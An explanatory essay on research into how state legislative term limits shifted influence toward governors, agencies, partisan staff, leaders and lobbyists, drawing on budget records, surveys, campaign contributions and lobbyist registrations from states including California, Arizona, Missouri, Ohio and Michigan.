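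Many legislators could not have made the lobbyists' comparison from experience. Suppose the first section's model chamber, with its 20% turnover, has an eight-year cap that first forces members out in 1998. Just over half the members reach the limit that year, and with the usual departures, about 61% of the seats change hands. After the 2000 election, only 23% of members have served in the chamber before the forced departures began. The other 77% would have had to guess how influential lobbyists used to be, while a lobbyist with ten years in the capitol would have seen both periods.

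That gives lobbyists an advantage as witnesses, but they were judging their own trade. They earn their living by convincing clients that they can influence decisions, so they have a reason to claim more influence than they have. They may also want to play it down in public, since few voters like the idea of powerful lobbyists. Legislators have a more obvious bias, because it's much more embarrassing to admit that a lobbyist had to explain a bill to them than that the governor outmaneuvered them.

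These motives could explain why, in the table, the two groups agree about governors and disagree about interest groups. The result for governors is the most convincing in the surveys, because two groups with different interests reached it by different comparisons. It is still open to some doubt, since both groups had heard the critics' forecasts.

The other difficulty is that "interest groups" includes both groups that gained from term limits and groups that lost. Thirteen years after Proposition 140, 32 of the 80 members of California's Assembly were in their first year, according to The Christian Science Monitor. That is 40%, almost exactly the share in the model chamber under a six-year cap. Lobbyists were teaching these members about subjects from the tax code to federal welfare funds, which gave the lobbyists many chances to influence the members' views.

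But the same newcomers made it harder for lobbyists to trade favors. The political scientist Bruce Cain told the newspaper that a lobbyist could no longer help a member now and expect something back later, because "there is no later on."

Both surveys could then be right. If six of ten lobbyists each gain one unit of influence because new members need their information, and the other four each lose one and a half units because their old friends have left, lobbyists as a whole have as much influence as before. If each lobbyist judges the profession's influence by their own experience, 60% will report a gain, while a legislator who rates interest groups as a whole will see no change. To find out whether this happened, researchers would have had to ask about particular groups and separate the long-established ones from the rest.

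### The Cato Institute's review

The Cato Institute, which supported limits, reviewed academic and other research and concluded that, contrary to critics' predictions, limits "have not strengthened interest groups, state bureaucracies, or legislative staffs". According to the review, limits had affected more than 700 seats by the end of 2000.

The surveys mostly support the review on staff, though the book on the 1995 survey said only "possibly" and the 2006 article left staff out of its summary. On interest groups, the review matches the legislators' answers but not those of most lobbyists. On bureaucracies, it conflicts with the lobbyists' answers and with the published findings from 2002, but not with the 2003 draft as the students described it.

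The more telling problem is that the review's list of conclusions omits governors, although Carey and colleagues had already reported a shift of influence toward them. That shift is the main evidence against the supporters' promise that ordinary members would gain influence. The list does include the weakening of leaders and seniority systems, so without the finding on governors, it implies that ordinary members gained the influence leaders lost.

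The review also claims that women, Hispanic and Asian-American candidates find it easier to enter term-limited legislatures, which researchers can check without asking anyone's opinion. Carey and colleagues found no systematic differences in the makeup of legislatures with and without limits. Niemi and Rulison point out that women's share of state legislative seats nationally rose from about 10% to 20% in the 15 years before limits began, and only to about 24% in the next 15. They acknowledge that limits sped up the election of Latino members in districts whose populations had already changed. The review was partly right about Latino candidates, but there is little evidence for its claim about women.

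A Cato Institute commentary argues more narrowly that there is little evidence that bureaucrats, lobbyists or staff have filled the "experience void" left by departing members "to the detriment of state-level democracy or public policy". That could be true even if influence shifted, provided the shift did no harm. The commentary also cites signs from Maine, Michigan and Ohio that having to build new relationships from scratch had unsettled lobbyists. Those signs are good evidence that term limits made lobbying more work, but weaker evidence about the results of lobbying.

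The Cato Institute's best argument is based on behavior rather than opinion. In a 2003 paper, it argued that career legislators, legislative staff, bureaucrats and lobbyists typically start, fund and manage the campaigns to repeal term limits. People rarely spend money to get rid of a rule that makes them more powerful, so their opposition suggests that they expected limits to hurt them, or that limits already had.

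This fairly challenges the claim that all lobbyists gained. It is weaker evidence about staff and agencies, whose employees may prefer experienced legislators simply because they are easier to work with. California staff had another reason to oppose term limits, because the initiative that imposed them also eliminated hundreds of staff jobs. The lobbyists with the most to lose are likely to be the most active in repeal campaigns.

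## 2001 to 2024: case studies and budget records on governors, agencies, staff and leaders

Legislators and lobbyists agreed in surveys that governors had gained influence, but the surveys measured only what people believed. From 2001, researchers also examined budgets, audit requests and bill histories, and compared these records with interviews in the state capitols. Three organizations that serve state legislators ran the largest of these studies, the Joint Project on Term Limits, with a group of political scientists.

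The work took three years. According to the National Conference of State Legislatures, one of the three organizations, the researchers ran two large surveys, collected data on every state legislator, interviewed hundreds of legislators, staff and other observers, and compiled records of the legislative process in nine states. They looked at states with and without term limits, and their state studies included California, Arizona and Ohio. Three University of Missouri researchers also studied Missouri's legislature.

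The project announced its findings in August 2006. According to Pew Charitable Trusts, Karl Kurtz, a lead researcher on the project, told reporters that term limits had weakened legislatures relative to governors, most visibly in the budget. Legislators had also lost influence to lobbyists. They relied on lobbyists to understand policy and on staff to understand the institution. They were also less willing to compromise because they knew each other less well. Kurtz added that this was "not the end of the world for legislatures", which kept their formal powers over laws, budgets and appointments.

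The project's sponsors exist to strengthen legislatures, and many of the people its researchers consulted disliked term limits. *Assessing Legislative Term Limits in Ohio*, from the Ray C. Bliss Institute of Applied Politics, reports that 81% of the Ohio observers who returned a questionnaire disapproved of term limits. The project also used the 2002 survey by Carey and colleagues, so its conclusion about governors partly repeats theirs. Both objections apply less to budget records.

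### How much California's legislature rewrote the governor's budget

Cain and Kousser compared what California's governors proposed to spend on health care, higher education and business services with what the legislature approved. They used the most detailed entries in the official documents, such as the roughly $1.78 million that Governor Jerry Brown proposed in 1980 for teaching at a single law school. The further the final amounts were from the proposals, the more the legislature had rewritten the budget.

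They chose these three areas because state officials had real discretion over the spending. By contrast, the number of inmates largely determines prison spending, and a ballot initiative guarantees schools a minimum amount.

A recession or a change of party control can also affect how much a legislature rewrites the governor's budget. Cain and Kousser therefore matched two budgets from before term limits with two from after. In 1980 and 2000, Democrats held both the governor's office and the legislature, and state spending grew by 13.3% and 17.4%. In 1987 and 1997, a Republican governor faced a Democratic legislature, and spending grew by 4.8% and 7.7%. The legislature made roughly 50% fewer changes after term limits.

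Budget records are better evidence than a rating of influence because they don't depend on anyone's memory or on what critics had predicted. A legislator's belief that the governor has become too powerful doesn't change the record of what the legislature did to a hospital program in 1987. Comparing California with itself over time also keeps the governor's constitutional powers roughly constant. A comparison between states would have to allow for differences in those powers, such as whether a governor can veto single items of spending.

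The remaining differences between the paired years mostly make the result more convincing. Cain and Kousser argue that tighter finances in 1980 should have led the legislature to make fewer changes that year than in 2000, when money was plentiful. In 1997, Governor Pete Wilson was also nearing the end of his last permitted term, when a governor usually has less to offer legislators.

But four budgets are a small sample. If each pair were equally likely to show a rise or a fall, both would show a fall one time in four by chance. The method also can't separate the effects of term limits from those of Proposition 140's staff cuts, or detect a governor who avoids changes by proposing what legislators already want.

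By contrast, a pilot study for the same project compared proposed and final totals for whole program areas over 20 years and found no clear effect of term limits. Totals can hide large changes to individual programs. Suppose the governor proposes $100 million each for two health programs, and the legislature moves $20 million from one to the other. The total stays at $200 million, but the changes to the two programs add up to $40 million.

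The two results are compatible if term-limited legislators still argued about how much to spend on health but no longer reworked the details. That would fit a loss of knowledge, since demanding more money for hospitals takes much less expertise than deciding which of 50 hospital programs should get it. It would also mean the governor had gained more control over the budget's details than over its broad priorities.

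Kousser took up the same question in his 2005 book. According to Wikisum's *Kousser*, another set of student notes, he treated budget talks as a game in which two sides divide a dollar, and found that less experienced legislatures had less influence over the budget. In his account, legislators under term limits settle sooner because they are less patient.

In a standard version of the game, a side gets a smaller share when it is less patient. The two sides take turns proposing how to split a dollar, and each accepts any offer at least as good as what it could get by waiting. Suppose both sides value a deal made one round later at 90% of the same deal today. If the governor makes the first offer, the governor gets (1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 53 cents, and the legislature gets 47. If the legislature instead values a delayed deal at only 70%, the governor gets (1 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.7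 × 0.9), or about 81 cents, and the legislature gets 19.

A member in a final session has good reason to be impatient, because they won't be there to try again in next year's budget. According to the notes, inexperienced legislators also misjudge how patient the governor is, so they may give in when the governor was about to.

### Other states' governors

Evidence from outside California is less uniform, but Pew Charitable Trusts reports that four in-depth case studies in the Joint Project found that legislators made far fewer changes to governors' budgets after term limits took effect. A similar pattern in several places makes it less likely that California's staff cuts were the whole explanation.

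Berman (2004), in *The Effects of Legislative Term Limits in Arizona*, drew on more than 50 interviews with legislators, lobbyists and other observers. The interviewees generally saw power moving gradually from the legislature to the governor, but thought this depended mainly on the governor's personality and whether the governor took the initiative, and had little to do with term limits.

The Ohio study also found that personalities mattered more than institutions. Its survey results on the governor are unusable because the report lists the governor's office among the institutions that lost influence but gives figures that would fit a large gain.

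Richardson, Valentine and Stokes (2004), in *Missouri Case Study*, examined the Missouri legislature just after the 2002 election, when term limits barred 73 of the 163 House members from running again. They found that neither the governor nor the agencies had become more powerful in the legislative process. The governor was a Democrat, and the new Republican majority in the House had its own program and a Speaker who had helped pay for many members' campaigns.

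Missouri therefore shows that inexperienced legislators don't always defer to the governor. A party with firm plans can reject the governor's without knowing much about them. But Richardson and colleagues doubted that this would last, and noted that new election districts and the change of party had added to the effects of term limits. California's budget comparison is more persuasive because the same party controlled the legislature in all four years.

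### Agencies face less scrutiny

Agencies can gain power either by shaping what the legislature decides or by escaping its attention afterward. The evidence for less attention is stronger.

In California, Cain and Kousser used records from 1985 to 2002 to count how often legislators asked agencies for more information after passing the budget. These requests fell sharply after Proposition 140. Legislators also ordered fewer state audits of agencies, and the audits they did order covered less. A committee chair in the state Senate said that agencies "know that they can wait us out" and would delay until the legislators responsible had left.

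Legislators could still conduct a serious investigation. Cain and Kousser describe the legislature's successful inquiry into Charles Quackenbush, the state's insurance commissioner, but think it depended on the skills of particular members. Many veterans were also still in the legislature at the time, since members who reached the Assembly's limit in 1996 could move to the Senate and stay until 2004.

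Some legislatures compensated by creating permanent audit offices. Two years after Florida's voters approved term limits, its legislature set up an office to review the performance of state agencies. Maine's legislature later created an independent auditing agency modeled on Florida's, according to Pew Charitable Trusts. Such offices can preserve knowledge of how a program has performed, but legislators still have to act on the findings.

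Agencies can also gain power because legislators don't want to make detailed decisions. In 2003, Missouri's House considered giving each department a single sum instead of separate amounts for its programs. The proposal would have cut the budget by about $700 million and let the departments choose where to make the cuts. More experienced members of the Senate preferred the traditional method, and the chair of its appropriations committee questioned whether it was good management to let department directors decide how to spend the money.

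There is less evidence that new members learned from agencies. Hardwick (2024), in *Limiting More Than Terms?*, surveyed state agency heads in the fall of 2016 about their dealings with legislators. She contacted 793 and received 110 complete replies, 40 of them from states with term limits. Legislators in those states sought out agency heads less often than legislators elsewhere, although Hardwick had expected them to do so more often because they had more to learn. Agency heads in those states also turned to legislators for information less often.

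Hardwick then controlled for other differences, such as agency size and the professionalism of the legislature. Under term limits, the odds that an agency head would report more frequent requests from legislators were still about two-thirds lower. The odds of reporting more frequent requests to legislators were about 70% lower.

She found no significant effect on contact in general, including phone calls, meetings and emails. But her sample was too small to show that contact was the same. Her estimate is compatible with anything from a 75% fall in the odds of more frequent contact to a 41% rise. About 14% of the agency heads responded, and those who did may have been unusual in how much they dealt with legislators.

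Hardwick's result still fits poorly with the theory that newcomers turn to career officials for the knowledge they lack. Perhaps new members don't know which official to ask, or they ask a lobbyist because one is already nearby. They may also ask an agency's junior staff, whom Hardwick did not survey.

Hardwick cites a 2022 study by Kroeger, which found that agencies request a higher share of bills where term limits or low resources constrain the legislature. This could explain how agencies gain influence while legislators consult them less, since an agency that writes a bill itself can shape legislation without being asked for advice.

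One lobbyist's behavior also supports the idea that agencies gained power. The Wilson Quarterly reports that the lobbyist, a former legislator from a southern state, often bypassed the legislature and went to agency officials because they could "outwait and outlast anyone". If many lobbyists did the same, their choices would be better evidence than their opinions, since they have to decide where to spend their time.

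### Committees stop fewer bills, and the upper chamber corrects more

Committees protect a legislature's influence partly by stopping bad bills before they reach the governor. In a random sample of 1,888 bills, Cain and Kousser found that California's committees killed 23.8% of the bills assigned to them before term limits and 16.5% afterward. The share of bills that failed to become law stayed the same, because appropriations committees and governors rejected more of them later. Cain and Kousser attribute more of this later screening to governors' vetoes than to the appropriations committees.

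The veto totals only partly support this. Under unified Democratic control, vetoes rose from 124 in the 1979–1980 session to 608 in 1999–2000. Under a Republican governor and a Democratic legislature, they fell from 603 in 1987–1988 to 548 in 1997–1998. If weaker committees had been the main cause, vetoes would probably have risen in both comparisons.

California's two chambers also help test whether members lacked knowledge or lacked a reason to care. Assembly members were new but could serve up to 14 years in the legislature, while most senators were experienced but had little time left. The share of bills that committees killed fell by 8.4 percentage points in the Assembly and 6.2 in the Senate. Cain and Kousser conclude that inexperience mattered more than short careers. But with fewer than 500 bills per chamber in each period, the 2.2-point difference between the chambers could easily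 be chance.

The Senate, the more experienced chamber, gained some control over the Assembly's work. Californians call it "hijacking" when legislators replace a bill's contents with something else. The Senate's hijacking of Assembly bills nearly doubled between 1993–1994 and 1997–1998. Long experience was therefore still an advantage inside the legislature, and members could keep that advantage by changing chambers.

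Such moves became common elsewhere too. In Ohio, 76% of senators in 2003 had served in the legislature before their latest election, compared with 29% before term limits. In Arizona, 19 of the 30 senators had served in the House, and Berman thought this made them less dependent on staff and lobbyists. Missouri's senators knew more than its representatives, but the House Speaker offset much of that advantage by refusing to negotiate.

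Arizona's best-known legislative mistake is weak evidence against term limits. In spring 2000, legislators offered large rebates to people who bought cars that ran on alternative fuels. The estimated cost was $3 million to $10 million, but the eventual cost exceeded $500 million. Some of Berman's interviewees blamed inexperience, but the legislature passed the law before term limits had forced anyone out, and did so at the House Speaker's insistence.

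### Lobbyists gain unevenly

In Ohio, 75% of surveyed observers thought lobbyists had gained influence and 5% thought they had lost it. Some of these observers were lobbyists. The Arizona interviews are more useful because Berman distinguished lobbyists who relied on old friendships from those who could work with newcomers.

Arizona's long-established lobbyists had lost much of their advantage because many new members didn't know who they were. Groups with enough money adapted by hiring more people or helping with campaigns. Some lobbyists also brought back bills that earlier legislatures had rejected, hoping nobody would remember why. But several newcomers told Berman they distrusted lobbyists, and some lobbyists complained that new members didn't consult them enough.

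Missouri's lobbyists began to meet candidates before they were elected. One senior legislator thought some groups now preferred to help elect sympathetic candidates, such as a banker who could explain banking to colleagues on the floor. Lobbyists spent about $1 million on gifts to public officials in 2003, 28% more than the year before. The increase may reflect greater opportunity or the cost of getting to know 90 new representatives at once.

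The Joint Project's report added that some lobbyists had become less careful about the truth, because they knew their dealings with a legislator would soon end. A member who catches a lobbyist in a lie can refuse to see that lobbyist again, but the punishment is brief if the member leaves next year instead of serving another ten.

### Staff who answer questions and staff who give direction

Opponents of term limits had expected staff to gain power because staff would hold the institutional memory. New members did rely on them. In the 2002 survey, 44 Arizona legislators rated, on a scale of one to five, how much different sources had helped them learn their job. Legislative staff had the highest average, 4.14, and party leaders had the lowest, 2.3.

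A new member may ask a nonpartisan analyst how to amend a bill, what current law says or whether the legislature has tried the idea before. The answers could change the member's mind, but the member still decides what the bill should do. Staff have more influence when they tell a member which bill to support or decide what the leadership will accept.

Nonpartisan staff in Missouri mostly provided the first type of help. They attended committee hearings, answered questions about procedure and drafted bills. One of them told Richardson and colleagues that new members asked more questions than their predecessors but that many were of the "Where's the bathroom?" type. This employee thought new members were getting their policy ideas from somewhere else.

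Partisan staff were more involved in strategy. An aide to Missouri's majority party described preparing members for debate by repeatedly questioning them about their bills and explaining how similar bills had fared. The aide found being relied on this much "very nerve wracking". Preparing a sponsor to defend a bill gives an aide many chances to suggest what should be in it, though it isn't the same as choosing the bill.

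Interviewees in Arizona also distinguished between nonpartisan staff, who gave new members basic information, and the leaders' partisan staff, who gave them policy direction. Some lobbyists in the House tried to persuade the leadership staff first, expecting the leaders to follow. Complaints that partisan staff had gained too much power came mainly from nonpartisan staff, Democrats in the minority and moderate Republicans. All three groups had reason to resent the partisan staff, so the lobbyists' behavior is more convincing evidence of that staff's power.

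Ohio's survey of 295 observers shows the difference in numbers.

| Group in Ohio | Observers who saw a gain in influence | Observers who saw a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbyists | 75% | 5% |
| Partisan staff | 70% | 5% |
| Party caucuses | 57% | 15% |
| Members' personal staff | 53% | 7% |
| Legislative leaders as a group | 36% | 33% |
| Administrative agencies | 33% | 39% |
| Legislative committees | 21% | 24% |
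| Nonpartisan staff | 20% | 25% |

The Ray C. Bliss Institute of Applied Politics counts agencies, committees and nonpartisan staff among those that lost power, but in a sample of this size, chance could explain the gap between gains and losses for each of them. The gains for partisan and personal staff are far too large to be due to chance. Interviews in Ohio suggested that new members asked leaders and partisan staff for advice on policy, and their personal staff for advice on the legislative process.

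Power did not simply follow institutional memory, or nonpartisan staff would have been among the main winners. Missouri had employed nonpartisan bill drafters since the 1940s, while its partisan staffs began to develop only in the late 1990s. Yet one lobbyist complained that the legislature's partisan staff had become "less experienced and more powerful". Their power probably came from their closeness to the leaders and their freedom to tell members what to do, which nonpartisan analysts do not have.

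Missouri's partisan staff were already growing before term limits removed many members, so limits may not be the main cause of their rise. Earlier growth is less likely to explain the results in Arizona and Ohio, but neither study compared its results with those from a similar state without limits.

Staff didn't always stay longer than legislators. In California, the number of committee consultants, who advise committees on policy, fell from 173 in 1990 to 143 in 1995 and recovered to 165 by 2000. The Assembly's chief consultants served much shorter periods than before, while the Senate kept its chief consultants longer and assigned the most experienced of them to its most junior chairs.

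Committee chairs also had less time to learn. Before term limits, chairs in both chambers had led their committees for an average of more than five years at the start of a session. In 1997–2000, the average was 4.2 years in the Senate and 2.5 in the Assembly. The Assembly's combination of new chairs and new advisers may have helped lobbyists and the governor more than it helped staff.

The Wilson Quarterly, summarizing a 2006 article by the journalist Alan Greenblatt, reported that staff turnover was often as high as turnover among legislators. It also reported little evidence that staff had used members' inexperience to impose their own views. However, an aide who quietly persuades a member may leave no evidence. Partisan staff probably gained influence on behalf of the leaders and caucuses they worked for, while nonpartisan staff became busier without gaining much power.

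### Weaker leaders with stronger formal powers

In Arizona, term limits made it harder for leaders to control their own members. In 1999, about 16 moderate House Republicans rebelled because a few leaders and the governor had written the budget in private. They called themselves the Mushroom Coalition because they felt leaders kept them in the dark. One member explained that the Speaker would be gone in a year and "can't put me in the doghouse for the next 10 years".

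About 20 Republican newcomers rebelled again in 2003. They changed the budget very little that year, but leaders set up study groups the next year to give more members a say. In this case, some influence passed from leaders to ordinary members, as supporters of term limits had promised. But leaders could still punish dissent, and in February 2004 the Speaker removed two moderate Republicans as committee chairs for defying him on a bill.

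Missouri's Speaker, by contrast, became more powerful than any of her modern predecessors. House Republicans had served an average of only 1.1 years when she took over, and about 50 of them felt obligated to her because she had helped their campaigns. One legislator estimated that she had "triple the amount of power" of an earlier Speaker. In Ohio, observers were split almost evenly on whether leaders as a group had gained or lost power, but the House Speaker and the Senate President had come to dominate the legislative process.

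In a 2020 study, political scientist Laine Shay compared the formal powers that chamber rules gave Speakers in almost every state's lower chamber from 1981 to 2015. The index he used measures a Speaker's control over matters such as committee assignments, committee staff and which committee considers a bill. Speakers in states with the strictest term limits had 11% more formal powers than those in states without term limits.

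His explanation is that new members lack the knowledge and relationships to pass important laws on their own, so they give the Speaker more power to organize the work. But members may have other reasons to do so. Shay found stronger Speakers in larger chambers and in states with closer competition between the parties.

Much of the apparent conflict between this result and the surveys by Carey and colleagues, in which leaders lost influence, arises because the surveys didn't measure formal power. A Speaker who will soon leave can't win loyalty by promising future posts, but members may still vote to give the Speaker full control over which bills reach a committee, because otherwise nothing would pass. The Speaker then has more formal power than before but may still have less influence.

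The surveys also asked about majority party leaders in general, while Shay studied only Speakers. Both findings could be right, as in Ohio, where two leaders gained a great deal while leaders as a group barely changed. A Speaker who personally decides more leaves less for the majority leader and committee chairs to decide.

Term limits may also weaken an officeholder without weakening the office. Butcher (2020), in *Testing the Limit*, argues that an institution's authority stays with its offices when the people in them leave. A Speaker who serves two years has all the powers in the rules, but may not have time to learn to use them well or to build the personal loyalty that once made those powers more effective.

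A Speaker can gain power over other members while the whole chamber loses power to the governor. Shay's findings therefore don't directly cast doubt on the view that term limits weaken legislatures, although he suggests they do. California's budget evidence and Shay's evidence on rules could both be correct. In Missouri, a stronger Speaker helped the House resist the governor, but her power came largely from campaign support and party unity, which Shay's index doesn't measure.

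Legislatures have tried to make short leadership careers more useful. The lower chambers in Arkansas and Florida choose a Speaker a year before the job begins. Since 2000, California's Assembly has installed its new Speaker in the spring of an election year, while the previous one is still available to give advice. Early selection gives a future leader time to learn, but it also makes it clear to members that the current leader will soon lose the ability to reward or punish them.

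Most of the state studies finished by 2004, only a few years after term limits first forced legislators out, so some of the disorder they found may have been temporary. Butcher concluded from original data and interviews with 101 state legislators that term limits had brought changes but that legislatures had largely adapted. Hardwick's 2016 survey still found that agencies and legislators exchanged less information under term limits, which suggests that not every working relationship had recovered.

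## 2001 to 2024: interviews, contributions and registrations on lobbyists

Most lobbyists in Moncrief and Thompson's survey thought term limits had helped interest groups, but legislators' ratings showed little sign of this. Researchers have also looked for evidence in other sources. They have used repeated interviews to study whom legislators ask for information, campaign contributions to study which legislators donors think are worth giving money to, and lobbyists' required client lists to study which lobbyists groups hire. None of these sources directly measures whether a lobbyist changed a law.

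### Whom Michigan's legislators ask

Term limits first forced members out of Michigan's lower house in 1998 and its Senate in 2002. Strickland and Crosson (2022), in *K Street on main*, report that turnover across the whole legislature rose from 19.6% in 2001 to 59.6% in 2003, one of the biggest shifts in their 28 years of data from all the states.

Marjorie Sarbaugh-Thompson and her colleagues at Wayne State University in Detroit interviewed the state's legislators while this was happening. They held more than 400 interviews in four rounds between 1998 and 2004, according to Wayne State University (2010). They wanted to know who or what influenced members' policy decisions, and how members settled conflicts within committees and parties. *Implementing Term Limits*, by Sarbaugh-Thompson and Thompson, later drew on 13 years of research and 460 interviews.

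Unlike the lobbyist survey, repeated interviews do not rely on memory. Michigan legislators said whom they were consulting at the time, and the researchers could compare the answers from different years.

In *Evaluating the Effects of Term Limits on the Michigan Legislature* (2018), the Citizens Research Council of Michigan drew on this research and concluded that term limits had failed to end legislators' cozy relationships with lobbyists. When members considered bills in committee, their key sources of information were organized groups and lobbyists, partisan staff, agency staff and the legislature's nonpartisan staff. The council also noted that local officials had been an important source before term limits. Sarbaugh-Thompson and Thompson found that legislators became less accessible to officials afterward.

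Many local officials also outlast legislators, and a city manager with 20 years in the job knows a great deal about how a state law on sewers works in practice. If long experience were enough to win new members' attention, these officials should have gained at least as much as lobbyists. But city managers have to run their cities, so they are less available than lobbyists, who are paid to be in the capitol when new members have questions.

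Michigan Public reported on the book in *Research on term limits shows lobbyists, special interests win* (2017), a headline that makes a stronger claim than these answers support. A member who asks a lobbyist about a bill may also ask a nonpartisan analyst and then vote against the lobbyist. The interviews are good evidence that lobbyists remained a major source of information, but weaker evidence that they got the outcomes they wanted. They also come from a single state, so they can't rule out that legislators elsewhere came to rely on lobbyists just as much.

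### Donors spread their money more evenly

Apollonio and La Raja (2006), in *Term Limits, Campaign Contributions, and the Distribution of Power in State Legislatures*, used campaign contributions to measure each legislator's power. They treated giving as a market in which groups pay legislators for policy favors. If donors instead give mainly to candidates who already agree with them, contributions reflect legislators' opinions more than their power.

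Apollonio and La Raja compared two election cycles in each of eight states. Arizona, California, Florida and Maine had term limits. Iowa, Massachusetts, Washington and Wisconsin did not, although Massachusetts and Washington had once passed them. The gap between cycles ranged from two years in Maine, Florida and some other states to 14 years in California (1986 and 2000). To make the amounts comparable, they converted them to 2002 dollars per 1,000 residents of a member's district.

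| Average contributions per 1,000 residents | With limits: before | With limits: after | Change | No limits: earlier | No limits: later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All incumbents | $983 | $690 | −30% | $763 | $891 | +17% |
| Party leaders | $2,646 | $1,196 | −55% | $1,420 | $2,516 | +77% |
| Committee chairs | $1,138 | $660 | −42% | $794 | $899 | +13% |
| Ordinary members | $839 | $693 | −17% | $724 | $790 | +9% |

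Party leaders received 3.2 times as much as ordinary members before term limits and 1.7 times as much afterward. In the states without limits, the ratio rose from 2.0 to 3.2. The figures for committee chairs cover only the most powerful committees and also include each committee's senior minority member.

After Apollonio and La Raja accounted for differences between states, party control and whether voters were also electing a governor, term limits were still associated with lower contributions in lower chambers. The drop was $517 per 1,000 residents, or more than $200,000 for a member of California's Assembly. In upper chambers the estimated drop was $169 per 1,000 residents, which could be due to chance. This fits the evidence that experienced members moved to the senate, where donors still knew people.

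The loss for leaders also fits legislators' survey answers, but the study may exaggerate it. It covered only incumbents running for reelection, which excludes members in their final permitted term. Under short limits, Speakers are often in that final term. The later figures may therefore omit some of the most powerful leaders, which would make leaders as a group look less attractive to donors than they were.

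Lower average contributions don't necessarily mean donors spent less. Apollonio and La Raja cite an earlier study of tobacco companies, which spent the same total after term limits as before but gave smaller amounts to more legislators. They call this a "retail" strategy. Before limits, a company could work "wholesale" by giving to a leader who would deliver other members' votes.

Contributions are better evidence of which legislators have power than of how much power lobbyists have. Contributions could fall because legislators can do less for donors, which would mean lobbyists are getting less from them. But they could fall just as much because new members need help so badly that they'll listen to a lobbyist who gives them nothing, which would mean lobbyists get the same hearing for less money.

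The retail strategy adds to a lobbyist's work. A bill needs 41 of 80 votes to pass California's Assembly. If a Speaker can no longer deliver those votes, a firm with ten lobbyists can send each of them to see about four members, while a charity's only lobbyist has to see all 41. Spreading power among more legislators may therefore favor the groups with the largest staffs, even if no legislator intends it.

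### Lobbyists with many clients lose some of them

The number of lobbyists registered in a state is a poor measure of their influence. If 100 organizations employ 20 lobbyists with five clients each, and later employ 50 with two clients each, registrations grow by 150% even though the same organizations are represented. Each lobbyist now speaks for fewer clients and may well be easier to ignore.

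Comparing the number of lobbyists in different states is no more reliable. Strickland and Crosson cite a finding that states where citizens can put laws on the ballot, as they can in nearly all term-limited states, have about 17% more interest groups than other states. States with term limits would probably have more lobbyists even without the limits. Registration rules also differ between states. Registrations in Michigan don't expire, and Arizona requires lobbyists' employees to register even if they never lobby a legislator.

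Strickland and Crosson instead measured how concentrated clients are among a few lobbyists, using lists of lobbyists and clients from 1986 to 2013. For each state and year, they calculated a density by dividing the number of pairs of clients that shared a lobbyist by the number of possible pairs, which is g(g − 1)/2 for g clients. The first 20 entries on Alaska's list for 2000 named 20 clients, and 3 of the 190 possible pairs shared a lobbyist, a density of 0.016. The first 20 entries for 2020 named 18 clients, and 11 of the 153 possible pairs shared a lobbyist, a density of 0.072.

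In the invented state above, 20 lobbyists with five clients each produce 200 pairs of clients that share a lobbyist, out of 4,950 possible pairs, a density of 0.040. With 50 lobbyists who have two clients each, 50 pairs share a lobbyist and the density is 0.010. The concentration of lobbying falls by three-quarters even though there are more lobbyists.

Lobbying in the states became more concentrated between 1989 and 2011, with average density rising from 0.017 to 0.032. Density rose less where legislators changed more often. After allowing for lasting differences between states and for national trends, Strickland and Crosson found that density fell by an average of 0.0046 when turnover increased by about ten percentage points from one session to the next.

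Strickland and Crosson then tested term limits separately, by comparing changes in states where limits took effect with changes elsewhere. Density was about 0.0053 lower under limits than in similar states without them, or about a sixth of the 2011 average. In a state with 100 clients, that means about 26 fewer pairs of clients sharing a lobbyist. The average effect is real but modest, since three clients leaving a lobbyist who had ten would remove 24 pairs. The two sets of states had been following similar trends before the limits, which makes it less likely that some older difference explains the result.

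They argue that this happens because lobbyists attract many clients by advertising whom they know. Access to the chair of the budget committee is useful to a hospital, a trucking company and a university. When the chair leaves, all three have less reason to hire the lobbyist who knew the chair. If clients mainly wanted lobbyists who could teach new members about policy, and the same few lobbyists were best at it, turnover should have made lobbying more concentrated.

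That reasoning is persuasive about friendships but doesn't show that expertise lost value. An expert on hospital funding has little to offer the trucking company, so a rise in demand for expertise could easily produce many lobbyists with a few clients each. Strickland and Crosson accept that turnover can disrupt particular relationships while increasing the influence lobbyists in general get from information.

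Less concentrated lobbying may still be good for clients. A lobbyist with dozens of clients can neglect some without their noticing, or represent some who want opposite things. Strickland and Crosson cite a 1996 study that found 220 state lobbyists registered for both tobacco and health care interests. Lobbyists with many clients also charge higher fees, which wealthy groups can more easily afford. But the lists don't record fees or what lobbyists achieved, so they can't show whether poorer groups won more often once the best-connected lobbyists had lost clients.

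### Former legislators have fewer friends left

Term limits force more legislators out of office, and opponents warned that these former legislators could become lobbyists. But Strickland (2020), in *The declining value of revolving door lobbyists*, found that interest groups hire fewer former legislators as lobbyists where turnover is higher, because the people those legislators know soon leave as well.

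In the model chamber from the first section, when a chair leaves to become a lobbyist and there is no cap, former colleagues make up 80% of the members in the next session, 64% in the second and 51% in the third. Under a six-year cap, the shares are 59%, 26% and zero. In a real legislature, the lobbyist loses these contacts more slowly, because some former colleagues will have moved to the senate, where the former chair can still call on them.

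Strickland (2023), in *The contingent value of connections*, measured what former legislators were worth to clients. He matched lists of lobbyists with the names of former state legislators for years around 1949, 1959, 1973, 1989 and 2009. Fee data were not widely available, so he counted clients. Data from five states showed that former legislators earned more than other lobbyists because they had more clients, and that they did not earn noticeably more per client.

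Among more than 102,000 lobbyist registrations, former legislators averaged about 2.6 more clients than other lobbyists. Each extra percentage point of turnover reduced this advantage by 0.04 to 0.09 clients, depending on which states Strickland included. He found no relationship between turnover and how many clients other lobbyists had.

In the model chamber, an eight-year cap raises turnover from 20% to 34%. At Strickland's rates, that 14-point increase would reduce a former legislator's advantage by 0.6 to 1.3 clients, or roughly a fifth to a half. This is only an illustration, because he measured turnover from every cause. Most of his records come from before term limits removed anyone, and members who lose an election may differ from those forced out by a limit.

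The effect was strongest in legislatures with many permanent employees. Where staff numbers were low, former legislators' advantage grew over time regardless of turnover. Strickland compared a legislature with 55 permanent staff to one with 1,047 to show the difference. He suggests that groups in states with large staffs can hire a former aide instead of a former member, and that a lobbyist who knows current aides doesn't need to know as many legislators. Where there are few staff, a former member may be the best choice available even after most of their friends have left.

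Supporters of term limits hoped to weaken the lobbyists with the closest ties to legislators. This evidence suggests that limits are least likely to do so in states where the legislature has few staff. It also suggests that some of the lost value may pass to former aides, who can sell their own connections, but Strickland couldn't test this because he had no usable lists of former staff.

### Members in their final term do less

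The argument about inexperience applies mostly to new members. A senator in a final term may have 14 years in the legislature and know when a lobbyist is exaggerating, but has less incentive to use that knowledge.

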